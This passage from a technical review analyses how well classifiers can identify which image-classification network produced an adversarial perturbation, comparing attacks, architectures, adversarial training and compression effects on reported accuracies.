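where σ is the error in the investigator's picture of the clean image. If both perturbations have length ℓ and the angle between them is φ, this becomes

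error = Φ( −ℓ · sin(φ/2) / σ )

The perturbation's length determines how well it stands out from the noise, and the angle measures how much the attack's perturbations differ between the two networks. Comparing attacks at equal length isolates the effect of the angle.

Four of the settings have lengths close enough to compare. These are again the rates for all four attributes on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ℓ2 length | True perturbation | Estimated perturbation |
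|---|---|---|---|
| PGD ℓ2, 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.4% | 57.1% |
| FGSM, 4 levels | 0.87 | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| PGD ℓ∞, 4 levels | at most 0.87 | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| PGD ℓ2, 1 | 1 | 93.6% | 63.0% |

When perturbations have equal length, ℓ2 PGD is the easiest attack to trace, even from estimates, though its lead over FGSM is small. It did poorly at the middle settings mostly because its perturbations were smaller. The attacks rank in the same order on CIFAR-100.

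ℓ∞ PGD is the hardest of the three to trace, and part of the reason may still be size. With a budget of 4 levels, the attack takes ten steps of half a level. If it starts from the clean image, a value can reach the limit only if its gradient has the same sign in at least nine of the ten steps. Many values will fall short, so the true length is below 0.87, but Yao and colleagues don't give it.

### Does CW hide its source by method or by size?

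CW perturbations on CIFAR-10 have an average ℓ2 length of only about 0.33. If size is what hides the source, ℓ2 PGD with a similarly small budget should be about as hard to trace. The closest budget is 0.25. On the ResNet9 networks, where the classifier infers three attributes and guessing scores 33.3%, it got 36.8% from images attacked with ℓ2 PGD and 35.4% from images attacked with CW. The other source models allow the same comparison for estimated and true perturbations:

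| Source models | Estimated, CW | Estimated, PGD ℓ2 at 0.25 | True, CW | True, PGD ℓ2 at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet9 | 64.5% | 62.2% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 65.3% | 70.2% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 62.7% | 77.2% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 55.6% | 45.2% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 68.7% | 70.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet9 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
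| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 35.3% | 35.7% | 89.4% | 99.7% |

When the investigator lacks the clean original and has to estimate the perturbation, accuracy averaged over the five CIFAR-10 architectures is 63.3% for CW and 65.1% for ℓ2 PGD at a budget of 0.25. ℓ2 PGD reaches 82.1% at a budget of 0.5, so most of CW's disadvantage in this setting comes from the small size of its perturbations.

Perturbation size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since CW perturbations are on average somewhat longer than 0.25. Linear interpolation between the two ℓ2 PGD results gives 70.5% accuracy at a length of 0.33, about seven points above CW. Size may also explain some of this remaining difference, because CW lengths vary from image to image. Accuracy rises more slowly as perturbations get longer, so the short ones lower average accuracy more than the long ones raise it.

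Perturbation size may also explain how well Dotter and colleagues could identify which of three ℓ2 attacks had produced an attacked image. On CIFAR-10, their classifier recognised FGSM 97% to 99% of the time, but DeepFool only 48% to 83% and CW 30% to 62%, depending on the source model. On MNIST, where the mostly black background hides little of the perturbation, it recognised CW 91% to 99% of the time.

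Perturbation size should matter much less when the classifier is given the true perturbation, yet it still does worse on CW perturbations, so the attack method must be responsible. The classifier gets all four attributes right for 79.3% of CW perturbations, compared with 97.8% for ℓ2 PGD at 0.25. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 66.2% and 95.3%.

This is odd, because a perfectly executed CW attack should preserve the gradient's magnitudes. Write m for the difference in logits that the attack tries to push below zero. With κ = 0, CW minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0). Setting the derivative to zero, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, gives

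δ = −λ · ∇m(x + δ), with λ between 0 and c/2

At the exact minimum, the perturbation points opposite to the margin's gradient at the attacked image, so it preserves the relative magnitudes of all the gradient's components, as a single ℓ2 step does.

The likeliest explanation is that the search stopped before reaching that minimum. Yao and colleagues allowed 50 iterations. In the original CW experiments, the optimiser usually came within 5% of the optimum only after up to 1,000. An unfinished search carries two distortions, and both would vanish at the minimum:

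- CW optimises over w instead of the pixel p = ½(tanh(w) + 1). A small change in w moves the pixel by 2p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.04 for a brightness of 250. Early in the search, bright and dark pixels therefore barely move, and the photograph itself leaves an imprint on the perturbation.
- The original attack used Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by its own recent size. Its first step changes every entry of w by the same amount, much like FGSM. If Yao and colleagues also used Adam, 50 steps may not have restored the relative magnitudes.

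Running the same attack for a few thousand iterations would test this. If it is right, accuracy on true perturbations should approach that of ℓ2 PGD.

Saving the image also damages CW perturbations. The same rough estimate as for ℓ2 PGD suggests that rounding to whole levels erases about 26% of the changes.

### Why changing c makes so little difference

Raising c from 1 to 10 changes the rate for all four attributes by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, for true and estimated perturbations alike. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the margin is a linear function near the image, starting at m₀ and falling as the perturbation moves against its gradient g. The best perturbation then has the length t that minimises

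t² + c · max(m₀ − t‖g‖₂, 0)

The solution is

t = min( c‖g‖₂/2 , m₀/‖g‖₂ )

For small c, the first expression applies. The perturbation grows with c but stops short of the decision boundary, so the attack fails. Once c exceeds 2m₀/‖g‖₂², the second expression applies, which is the distance to the boundary and does not depend on c. A real search still produces somewhat larger perturbations for large c, because its early steps overshoot.

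The results at c = 0.1 are consistent with this explanation. Some of those perturbations are presumably shorter, and the rate from estimates drops from 19.4% to 14.6%, while the rate from true perturbations stays high at 83.0%. If the image hasn't changed, a classifier can only guess, so at most about 17% of these perturbations can have been empty.

Tiny ImageNet is an exception. Accuracy on estimated perturbations is 35.3% at c = 1 and 53.2% at c = 10. The lower figure is close to guessing, so the estimator and classifier may have failed to learn anything useful in that run.

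DeepFool also looks for the nearest point across the boundary, so it should leave similar perturbations. *PRAT* (2023), a study of how to identify attacks from images, found that CW, DeepFool and a related attack called NewtonFool overlap in its classifier's internal representation. *PRAT* took this to mean that the three produce similar patterns, but its classifier worked with patterns extracted from the attacked images, and these mostly highlighted the object in the picture. All three attacks are weak, so they may have looked alike because the extraction recovered little of any of them.

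### AutoAttack and attacks designed to transfer

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with an automatically chosen step size. The third, FAB, searches for a small perturbation, as CW does, and the fourth, Square, is query-based. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On ordinary networks like those of Yao and colleagues, Auto-PGD alone can probably break nearly all the images that AutoAttack breaks.

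One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the *difference of logits ratio*. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and z_y the correct label's logit, this is

−( z_y − highest other logit ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged but changes the cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident.

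AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD but no better at hiding its source. The table gives three-attribute accuracy for the ResNet9 networks:

| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD ℓ∞, 8 levels | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| AutoAttack ℓ∞, 8 levels | 74.8% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| PGD ℓ2, 0.5 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| AutoAttack ℓ2, 0.5 | 56.3% | 86.9% | 99.95% |

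The step size probably explains the difference for the ℓ∞ version. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to move any value in the allowed range to the edge or beyond, and the projection leaves it at exactly +ε or −ε. The perturbation after one step is therefore an FGSM pattern. Later steps change it, and Auto-PGD halves the step size whenever progress stalls, but more values are likely to end at ±ε than in a PGD attack with steps of ε/8.

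Attackers who want their images to fool other networks often modify PGD. MI-FGSM carries momentum from one step to the next, and DMI-FGSM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient. Both should favour the part of the gradient that networks share, which would make the source harder to identify, but the effect is small. At a budget of 8 levels, accuracy on true perturbations is 95.1% for PGD, 94.3% for MI-FGSM and 90.9% for DMI-FGSM. On estimated perturbations, the three are within 1.3 points of each other.

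### Attacks that use only the network's outputs

If the gradient carries the trace, an attack that never uses the gradient should leave very little of it. Yao and colleagues included three query-based attacks, of which two estimate the gradient from the network's outputs and one does not.

| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 8 levels | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
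| ZO-signSGD, 8 levels | 42.5% | 61.2% | 84.9% |
| Square ℓ∞, 8 levels | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| Square ℓ2, 0.5 | 36.2% | 42.3% | 44.1% |

NES comes from Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. It adds random noise u to the image, then subtracts the same noise, and compares the two outputs. Averaging over N random directions gives an estimate of the gradient of the output F:

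ĝ = (1 / 2Nσ) · Σᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

where σ now stands for the size of the noise. The attack then takes a PGD step using the sign of ĝ. ZO-signSGD, from Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, also keeps only signs. As Yao and colleagues ran it, it compares each noisy output with the output for the current image instead of with a mirrored copy.

These estimates are poor at any single step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Yao and colleagues allowed only ten queries per estimate. With ten random directions, the estimated sign of a typical entry is right about 52% of the time. But the errors at different steps are independent, so they partly cancel. If the true gradient stayed the same for all 500 steps, about 85% of the final signs would be right. This calculation is rough, since the gradient changes along the way and the attack may stop sooner,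 but it shows how a perturbation can reveal information about the gradient even when the attacker never sees the gradient.

The same calculation suggests that NES perturbations are small. Each step moves a value by about 0.13 levels, and steps in the wrong direction undo much of the progress. After 500 steps, the typical change would be about 4 levels, half the budget. That may be one reason accuracy falls so far, from 83.3% to 58.9%, when the investigator has only an estimate.

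Square works by trial and error. The ℓ∞ version (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*) starts with random vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel raised or lowered by the full budget. It then tries random changes to square regions, keeping each change only if it makes the network's loss worse, and stops once the network gives a wrong answer.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 13 pixel levels, successful runs of Square Attack took a median of 24 queries for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16. In at least half of the successful attacks on VGG-16, the random opening stripes were enough, so the finished perturbation reveals almost nothing about the network except that the stripes worked. Each later query adds at most about one bit of information, which is whether the attack kept the square it tried.

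Replacing the estimated perturbation with the true one raises accuracy on ResNet9 from 64.5% to 96.7% for CW, but only from 44.1% to 44.4% for ℓ∞ Square. CW's perturbations contain a trace that is hard to separate from the image, while Square's seem to contain little trace at all.

The contrast between Square and the other two attacks, NES and ZO-signSGD, is good evidence that information about the model leaks mainly through the gradient. All three attacks see only the model's outputs, so the attacker's level of access can't explain the difference. The number of queries might explain part of it, because Square may have stopped much earlier. Letting Square continue to its limit of 5,000 queries even after it fools the network would test this.

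Even Square's 44% is above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The classifier may be detecting how hard each network was to fool, since a longer attack leaves more squares, and smaller ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because, for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully contains the most positions of a convolution kernel. Kernel size might therefore also have a slight effect on which squares the attack keeps.

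## Where identification of the source model fails

In almost every result so far, the classifier was tested on the same attack, against the same networks, that it had trained on. An investigator can't count on this, because the attacker may have used an attack or network the classifier hasn't trained on, and a website may have compressed the image.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Yao and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on others, using true perturbations from the 27 ResNet9 networks. Each classifier infers three attributes, and guessing scores 33.3%. Each row below is a classifier, and each column is a test attack. The mixture in the last row contains ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ2 PGD, CW and ZO-signSGD.

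| Trained on | FGSM | PGD ℓ∞ | PGD ℓ2 | CW | NES | Square ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.9% | 85.4% | 42.3% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 64.9% | 95.1% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 61.6% | 33.6% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 99.6% | 64.7% | 41.5% | 32.6% |
| CW | 88.5% | 82.6% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 62.2% | 32.8% |
| NES | 52.9% | 53.6% | 66.5% | 54.3% | 83.3% | 33.5% |
| Square ℓ∞ | 40.0% | 40.1% | 35.0% | 34.5% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
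| Mixture | 94.9% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 97.6% | 88.2% | 33.4% |

Yao and colleagues find that a classifier trained on one attack stays accurate on other attacks in the same group, where the three groups are ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks, and the two attacks that estimate the gradient from queries. For example, a classifier trained on ℓ2 PGD gets 99.9% on the ℓ2 version of AutoAttack, and one trained on NES gets 83.9% on ZO-signSGD. Accuracy can fall to chance level on attacks from a different group. The classifier trained on ℓ2 AutoAttack scores 34% to 35% on all three ℓ∞ attacks.

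These groups of attacks are loose. FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD are in the same group, but a classifier trained on PGD gets only 64.9% on FGSM, while one trained on CW, which is in a different group, gets 88.5%.

CW may be the best single attack to train on because its perturbations vary in length. The other gradient-based attacks use a fixed budget, so training on one of them exposes the classifier to perturbations of roughly one size. Even a mild mismatch in strength caused a drop of at least 17 points earlier, and here an FGSM perturbation is more than three times as long as an ℓ2 PGD one. Some of the loss between groups is therefore probably due to size rather than attack method. Scaling every perturbation to the same length before training would show how much of the loss is due to size.

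The CW row also shows that CW and FGSM perturbations share a usable trace. A classifier trained on FGSM gets only 42.5% on CW, probably because it learned other cues.

Training on a mixture of attacks helps a lot. The mixture didn't include FGSM, NES or AutoAttack, yet the classifier was 94.9% accurate on FGSM, 88.2% on NES, and at least 98.3% on both versions of AutoAttack. It did better on NES than the classifier trained on NES alone, perhaps because it had more training data. With estimated perturbations, its accuracy fell to 87.4% on FGSM and 65.5% on NES.

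But each of those attacks was similar to another attack in the mixture. Square was the only attack without a similar one there, and the classifier did no better than guessing on its ℓ∞ version. Square is a poor test, though, because even a classifier trained on it gets only 44%. A better test would leave out of the mixture both attacks that estimate the gradient, then test the classifier on them.

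### Architectures missing from the training data

Yao and colleagues ran the same kind of test across architectures. Each classifier trained on attacks on the 27 networks of one architecture, then inferred the kernel size, activation function and pruning level of networks with another. These are the results for true FGSM perturbations at 8 levels:

| Trained on | VGG11 | VGG13 | ResNet9 | ResNet18 | ResNet20 |
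|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 92.4% | 45.6% | 40.2% | 42.3% | 38.1% |
| VGG13 | 44.2% | 98.7% | 47.7% | 40.9% | 46.4% |
| ResNet9 | 44.0% | 46.7% | 96.9% | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| ResNet18 | 37.9% | 49.3% | 55.1% | 97.6% | 53.5% |
| ResNet20 | 34.5% | 53.6% | 46.9% | 53.6% | 97.7% |
| All five | 89.0% | 96.2% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

On architectures the classifier wasn't trained on, accuracy averages 45% for FGSM and CW and 49% for ℓ∞ PGD. A classifier would score 45% if it identified one attribute a little under 70% of the time and guessed the other two. Training on an architecture from the same family doesn't reliably help. On VGG13, the classifier trained on VGG11 scores 45.6%, while the one trained on ResNet20 scores 53.6%.

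Still, all 60 results for unfamiliar architectures are above 33.3%, some only barely. None of the test networks appeared in training, so the classifier can't have recognised them individually. This is the paper's best evidence that part of the trace belongs to the attribute itself, but that part is small, given that the classifiers reach 91% to 99% on familiar networks.

For FGSM, a single classifier trained on all five architectures scores only 2.5 to 3.4 points lower than separate classifiers for each, but this doesn't help with a sixth architecture. Yao and colleagues don't report training on four architectures and testing on the fifth, which would show whether variety helps a classifier learn the more general part of the trace.

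### Networks whose attacks transfer to each other

The classifier often confuses networks whose attacks transfer easily to each other, such as those that differ only in pruning. Yao and colleagues explain this confusion by how closely the networks' gradients align. The input gradients of an unpruned ReLU network had an average correlation of 0.25 with those of its 37.5% pruned counterpart, and 0.12 with those of a tanh network.

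Joshi and colleagues found something similar in speech. Three of their four source models were variants of ResNet34, and their classifier most reliably identified attacks on the fourth, which had a very different architecture.

This seems to conflict with the effect of perturbation strength, since a larger ε helps an attack transfer and also makes its source easier to identify. The two findings come from different comparisons. Take an ℓ2 step of length ℓ on network A, and let R be the cosine between A's gradient and B's. B's loss rises by about ℓ · R · ‖g_B‖₂. In the toy model of detection, an investigator choosing between A and B is wrong with probability

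error = Φ( −(ℓ/σ) · √((1 − R)/2) )

A longer perturbation raises B's loss more (if R is positive) and also lowers the error. At a fixed length, better alignment raises B's loss more but increases the error. Some made-up values show both effects:

| Length ℓ | Alignment R | Rise in B's loss, in units of σ‖g_B‖₂ | Wrong network named |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| σ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% |
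| 2σ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 2σ | 0.9 | 1.8 | 33% |

The toy model also suggests that alignment can't be the whole explanation, because raising R from 0.12 to 0.25 shrinks the square root only from 0.66 to 0.61, which would hardly affect the error. The investigator in the toy model knows each network's perturbation for the given image, but a real classifier has to rely on patterns that recur across images. Two networks that differ only in pruning probably share most of those patterns, even though their gradients for any one image are far from identical.

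MI-FGSM and DMI-FGSM, which are designed to transfer to other networks, were only slightly harder to parse than PGD at perturbation strengths of 8 and 12 levels, so an attacker who uses them gains very little concealment. At 12 levels, accuracy on true perturbations was 93.9% for MI-FGSM and 90.7% for DMI-FGSM, compared with 94.9% for PGD.

The cases that are harder to trace may also be the ones investigators see more often. When adversarial images computed on one model succeed against another, the two models tend to be similar. Fang and colleagues found the same problem with their marked copies, where images that also fooled another copy were harder to trace.

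### Changing the target model's design

Yao and colleagues proposed a defence based on the link between transfer and design, in which the owner of the target model gives it different attributes from the source model. Changing all three attributes raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0% to 66.3%, and changing only the kernel size and activation function raised it to 63.3%. Whichever attributes changed, accuracy on clean images stayed between 90.1% and 91.8%, compared with 90.7% for the original model.

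The 0% is a misleading baseline. Each combination of attributes had only one network, so the target with the same design as the source was the source itself, and the attacker had computed the images directly on it. Any other network would probably have done better, even one with the same design but different random starting weights. When Mądry and colleagues tested this, an independently trained copy scored 14 points higher than the source on the attacked images, though their networks were adversarially trained, so the gain could be quite different here. Without a retrained copy of the same design, one can't tell how much of the 66.3% comes from the change of design.

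Some evidence suggests that a model's design matters more than retraining. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured how similar 69 architectures are by how well attacks transfer between them. Changing the starting weights or training settings affected similarity less than changing the architecture did. But the paper compared whole architectures, such as a ResNet and a vision transformer, not different kernel sizes within a ResNet9.

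The defence also depends on knowing the source model's attributes, and it does not protect against someone who can attack the new model directly. An attacker could also compute each image on several networks at once, which Liu and colleagues found makes the image more likely to fool an unseen network.

### Adversarially trained source models

Yao and colleagues also made adversarially trained versions of the 27 ResNet9 networks. They trained and tested new classifiers on attacks against these versions, again using true perturbations.

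| Attack | Standard source models | Adversarially trained source models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.9% | 53.0% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 95.1% | 54.1% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 99.6% | 81.0% |
| CW | 96.7% | 35.5% |

One proposed explanation is that adversarially trained networks have smaller input gradients, which carry less information about the model. Their gradients had an average ℓ2 length of about 0.26, compared with 5.49 for the standard networks.

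For three of the four attacks, this can't be the direct cause. Multiplying a gradient g by any positive number a changes neither its signs nor its direction:

sign(a·g) = sign(g) and a·g / ‖a·g‖₂ = g / ‖g‖₂

FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD use only the signs of the gradient's components, and ℓ2 PGD divides the gradient by its length. Shrinking a gradient to a twentieth of its length would therefore not change any of the three perturbations, apart from numerical errors. The cause of the identification failure must lie mainly in the gradients' directions.

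Adversarially trained networks may have more similar gradients than standard ones. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) computed attacks on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacks changed pixel values in ImageNet photographs by up to 16 levels. Adversarially trained targets correctly classified 48.1% of the images computed on standard networks, but only 13.2% of those computed on other adversarially trained networks. For standard targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%.

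*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also suggests this. It compared ResNets and VGGs by checking whether images with similar representations in one network also had similar representations in another. Adversarially trained networks matched closely on this measure, even across architectures. If adversarial training pushes networks towards the same solution, fewer differences remain to tell them apart. Neither paper tried to identify a source model, so this evidence is indirect.

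The 81.0% for ℓ2 PGD shows that the gradient's direction still carries plenty of information, but information seems to be missing from the signs. This could happen if adversarial training concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels. The remaining entries would be close to zero, with signs that depend on incidental details of the image. FGSM would enlarge those entries to the full budget, obscuring the informative ones, while an ℓ2 step would keep them small. Keeping only the largest entries of each gradient before taking signs would test this.

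CW is the only attack for which small gradients may matter. In the earlier simplified case with a linear margin, halving the gradient's length quadruples the c that CW needs to reach the decision boundary. At c = 1, the attack may often have failed on the adversarially trained networks, and many implementations then return the original image, which contains no trace of the source model. Repeating the test with a larger c would show whether this happened.

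Classifiers trained on standard source models did no better than guessing on adversarially trained ones, scoring between 31.7% and 35.7% across all 16 pairings of training and test attacks. The two sets of networks have the same kernel sizes and activation functions, so a classifier that had learned lasting signs of either should have done better than chance. Adversarial training may have weakened those signs, but the result fits better with classifiers that rely mostly on features specific to the individual networks they were trained on.

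### Compression and resizing

Many images online have been compressed with JPEG. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With the usual tables at quality 75, the steps for brightness range from about 5 for coarse patterns to about 60 for fine ones.

An FGSM perturbation of 8 levels with random-looking signs typically adds no more than about 8 to each pattern. Where the photograph has little fine detail, rounding to steps of 50 or 60 completely removes the fine part of the perturbation. Some of the coarse part survives, and more of it survives when ε is larger. The trace of kernel size that Caro and colleagues found in high frequencies would be among the first features lost.

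Early tests of JPEG compression as a defence show the same dependence on perturbation size. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) reports that compression often restored much of a network's accuracy on images with small FGSM perturbations, but wasn't enough for larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that JPEG easily removes DeepFool's minimal perturbations.

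These experiments measured whether the attack still worked, but an attack can stop working while some of its trace remains. Nicholson and Emanuele provide more direct evidence from JPEG residues, the parts of an attacked image that compression removes. Their classifier identified the attack and its strength far more often from these residues than from the attacked image itself, so compression evidently removes much of what identifies an attack. However, they used only one source network.

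Resizing should cause a different problem, because it changes the scale of any regular pattern in the perturbation and might lead a classifier to give a confident wrong answer. If a kernel 5 pixels wide left correlations reaching 4 pixels, halving the picture's width and height would shorten them to 2, the range expected from a kernel 3 pixels wide. The 16-pixel grid of a vision transformer would shrink to 8 pixels, the size of a JPEG block. If the resizing averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, it also halves the typical size of a perturbation with independent signs, while barely weakening the smooth parts of the photograph.

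Yao and colleagues tested neither kind of processing, and apparently no one else has published a test of source-model identification after either. The nearest evidence is from *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018), in which a classifier that identified the generator of an image failed completely after added noise or JPEG compression at qualities from 10 to 75. Retraining on processed images fully restored its accuracy for blurring, cropping and changes of lighting, but only partly for noise and JPEG. It helped very little when images had undergone a random combination of all five. An adversarial perturbation leaves a much fainter trace than a generator, which produces the whole picture, so identifying its source model would probably be harder after such processing.

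### Several source models, or one outside the list

An adversarial image computed on several networks at once carries a weaker trace of each. In the earlier simplification, which splits a gradient into a shared part and a model's own part, the model's own part makes up 98% of the squared length when R = 0.02. Averaging four such gradients reduces each model's own part to about 23% of the average's squared length and raises the shared part from 2% to about 8%. A classifier trained on images from single networks can also output only one kernel size, even if the four networks had different ones. It might still identify an attribute that all four share, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

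The direct tests of combined sources used model copies with planted differences. Hu and colleagues could often identify both of two cooperating attackers, but they had designed the masks and knew how many attackers there were, advantages that an investigator with ordinary networks lacks.

A more basic problem arises when the source model is not one of the candidates, because the classifier always outputs one of them. Suppose it identifies the architecture correctly 97.9% of the time when the source is one of its five candidates, but only 40% of attackers use one of those. It would then be right about 39% of the time overall, and its output would not show which cases were wrong.

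Predicting broader categories could help. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict only whether the source was a ResNet or a VGG and whether it had few or many layers, and it was wrong about 1% of the time on each question. In principle, it could be useful for an unfamiliar ResNet. But they tested it only on familiar networks, and Vonderfecht and Liu's classifiers did barely better than guessing on familiar architectures that other researchers had trained.

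Research on generated images has the same limitation. *SPRINT* (2025) notes that existing methods can reach high accuracy when all the candidate generators are known. Its method trains a separate network for each candidate to predict hidden pixels, and picks the candidate whose network makes the smallest errors. A similar method for adversarial attacks could return no answer when every candidate fits badly, though researchers would have to measure how often it wrongly rejects a known source.

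Unfamiliar conditions seem to impair the detection of adversarial inputs less than the identification of their source model. Joshi and colleagues left the CW attack out of the training data, and their detector still separated CW recordings from clean ones with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They didn't test whether their classifier could still identify the source model.

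All these failures can happen even when the attacker isn't trying to hide the source model. An attacker who wants to avoid identification, or to make the evidence point to someone else's model, could make them more likely. None of the experiments on ordinary networks measured how well identification works against such an attacker.
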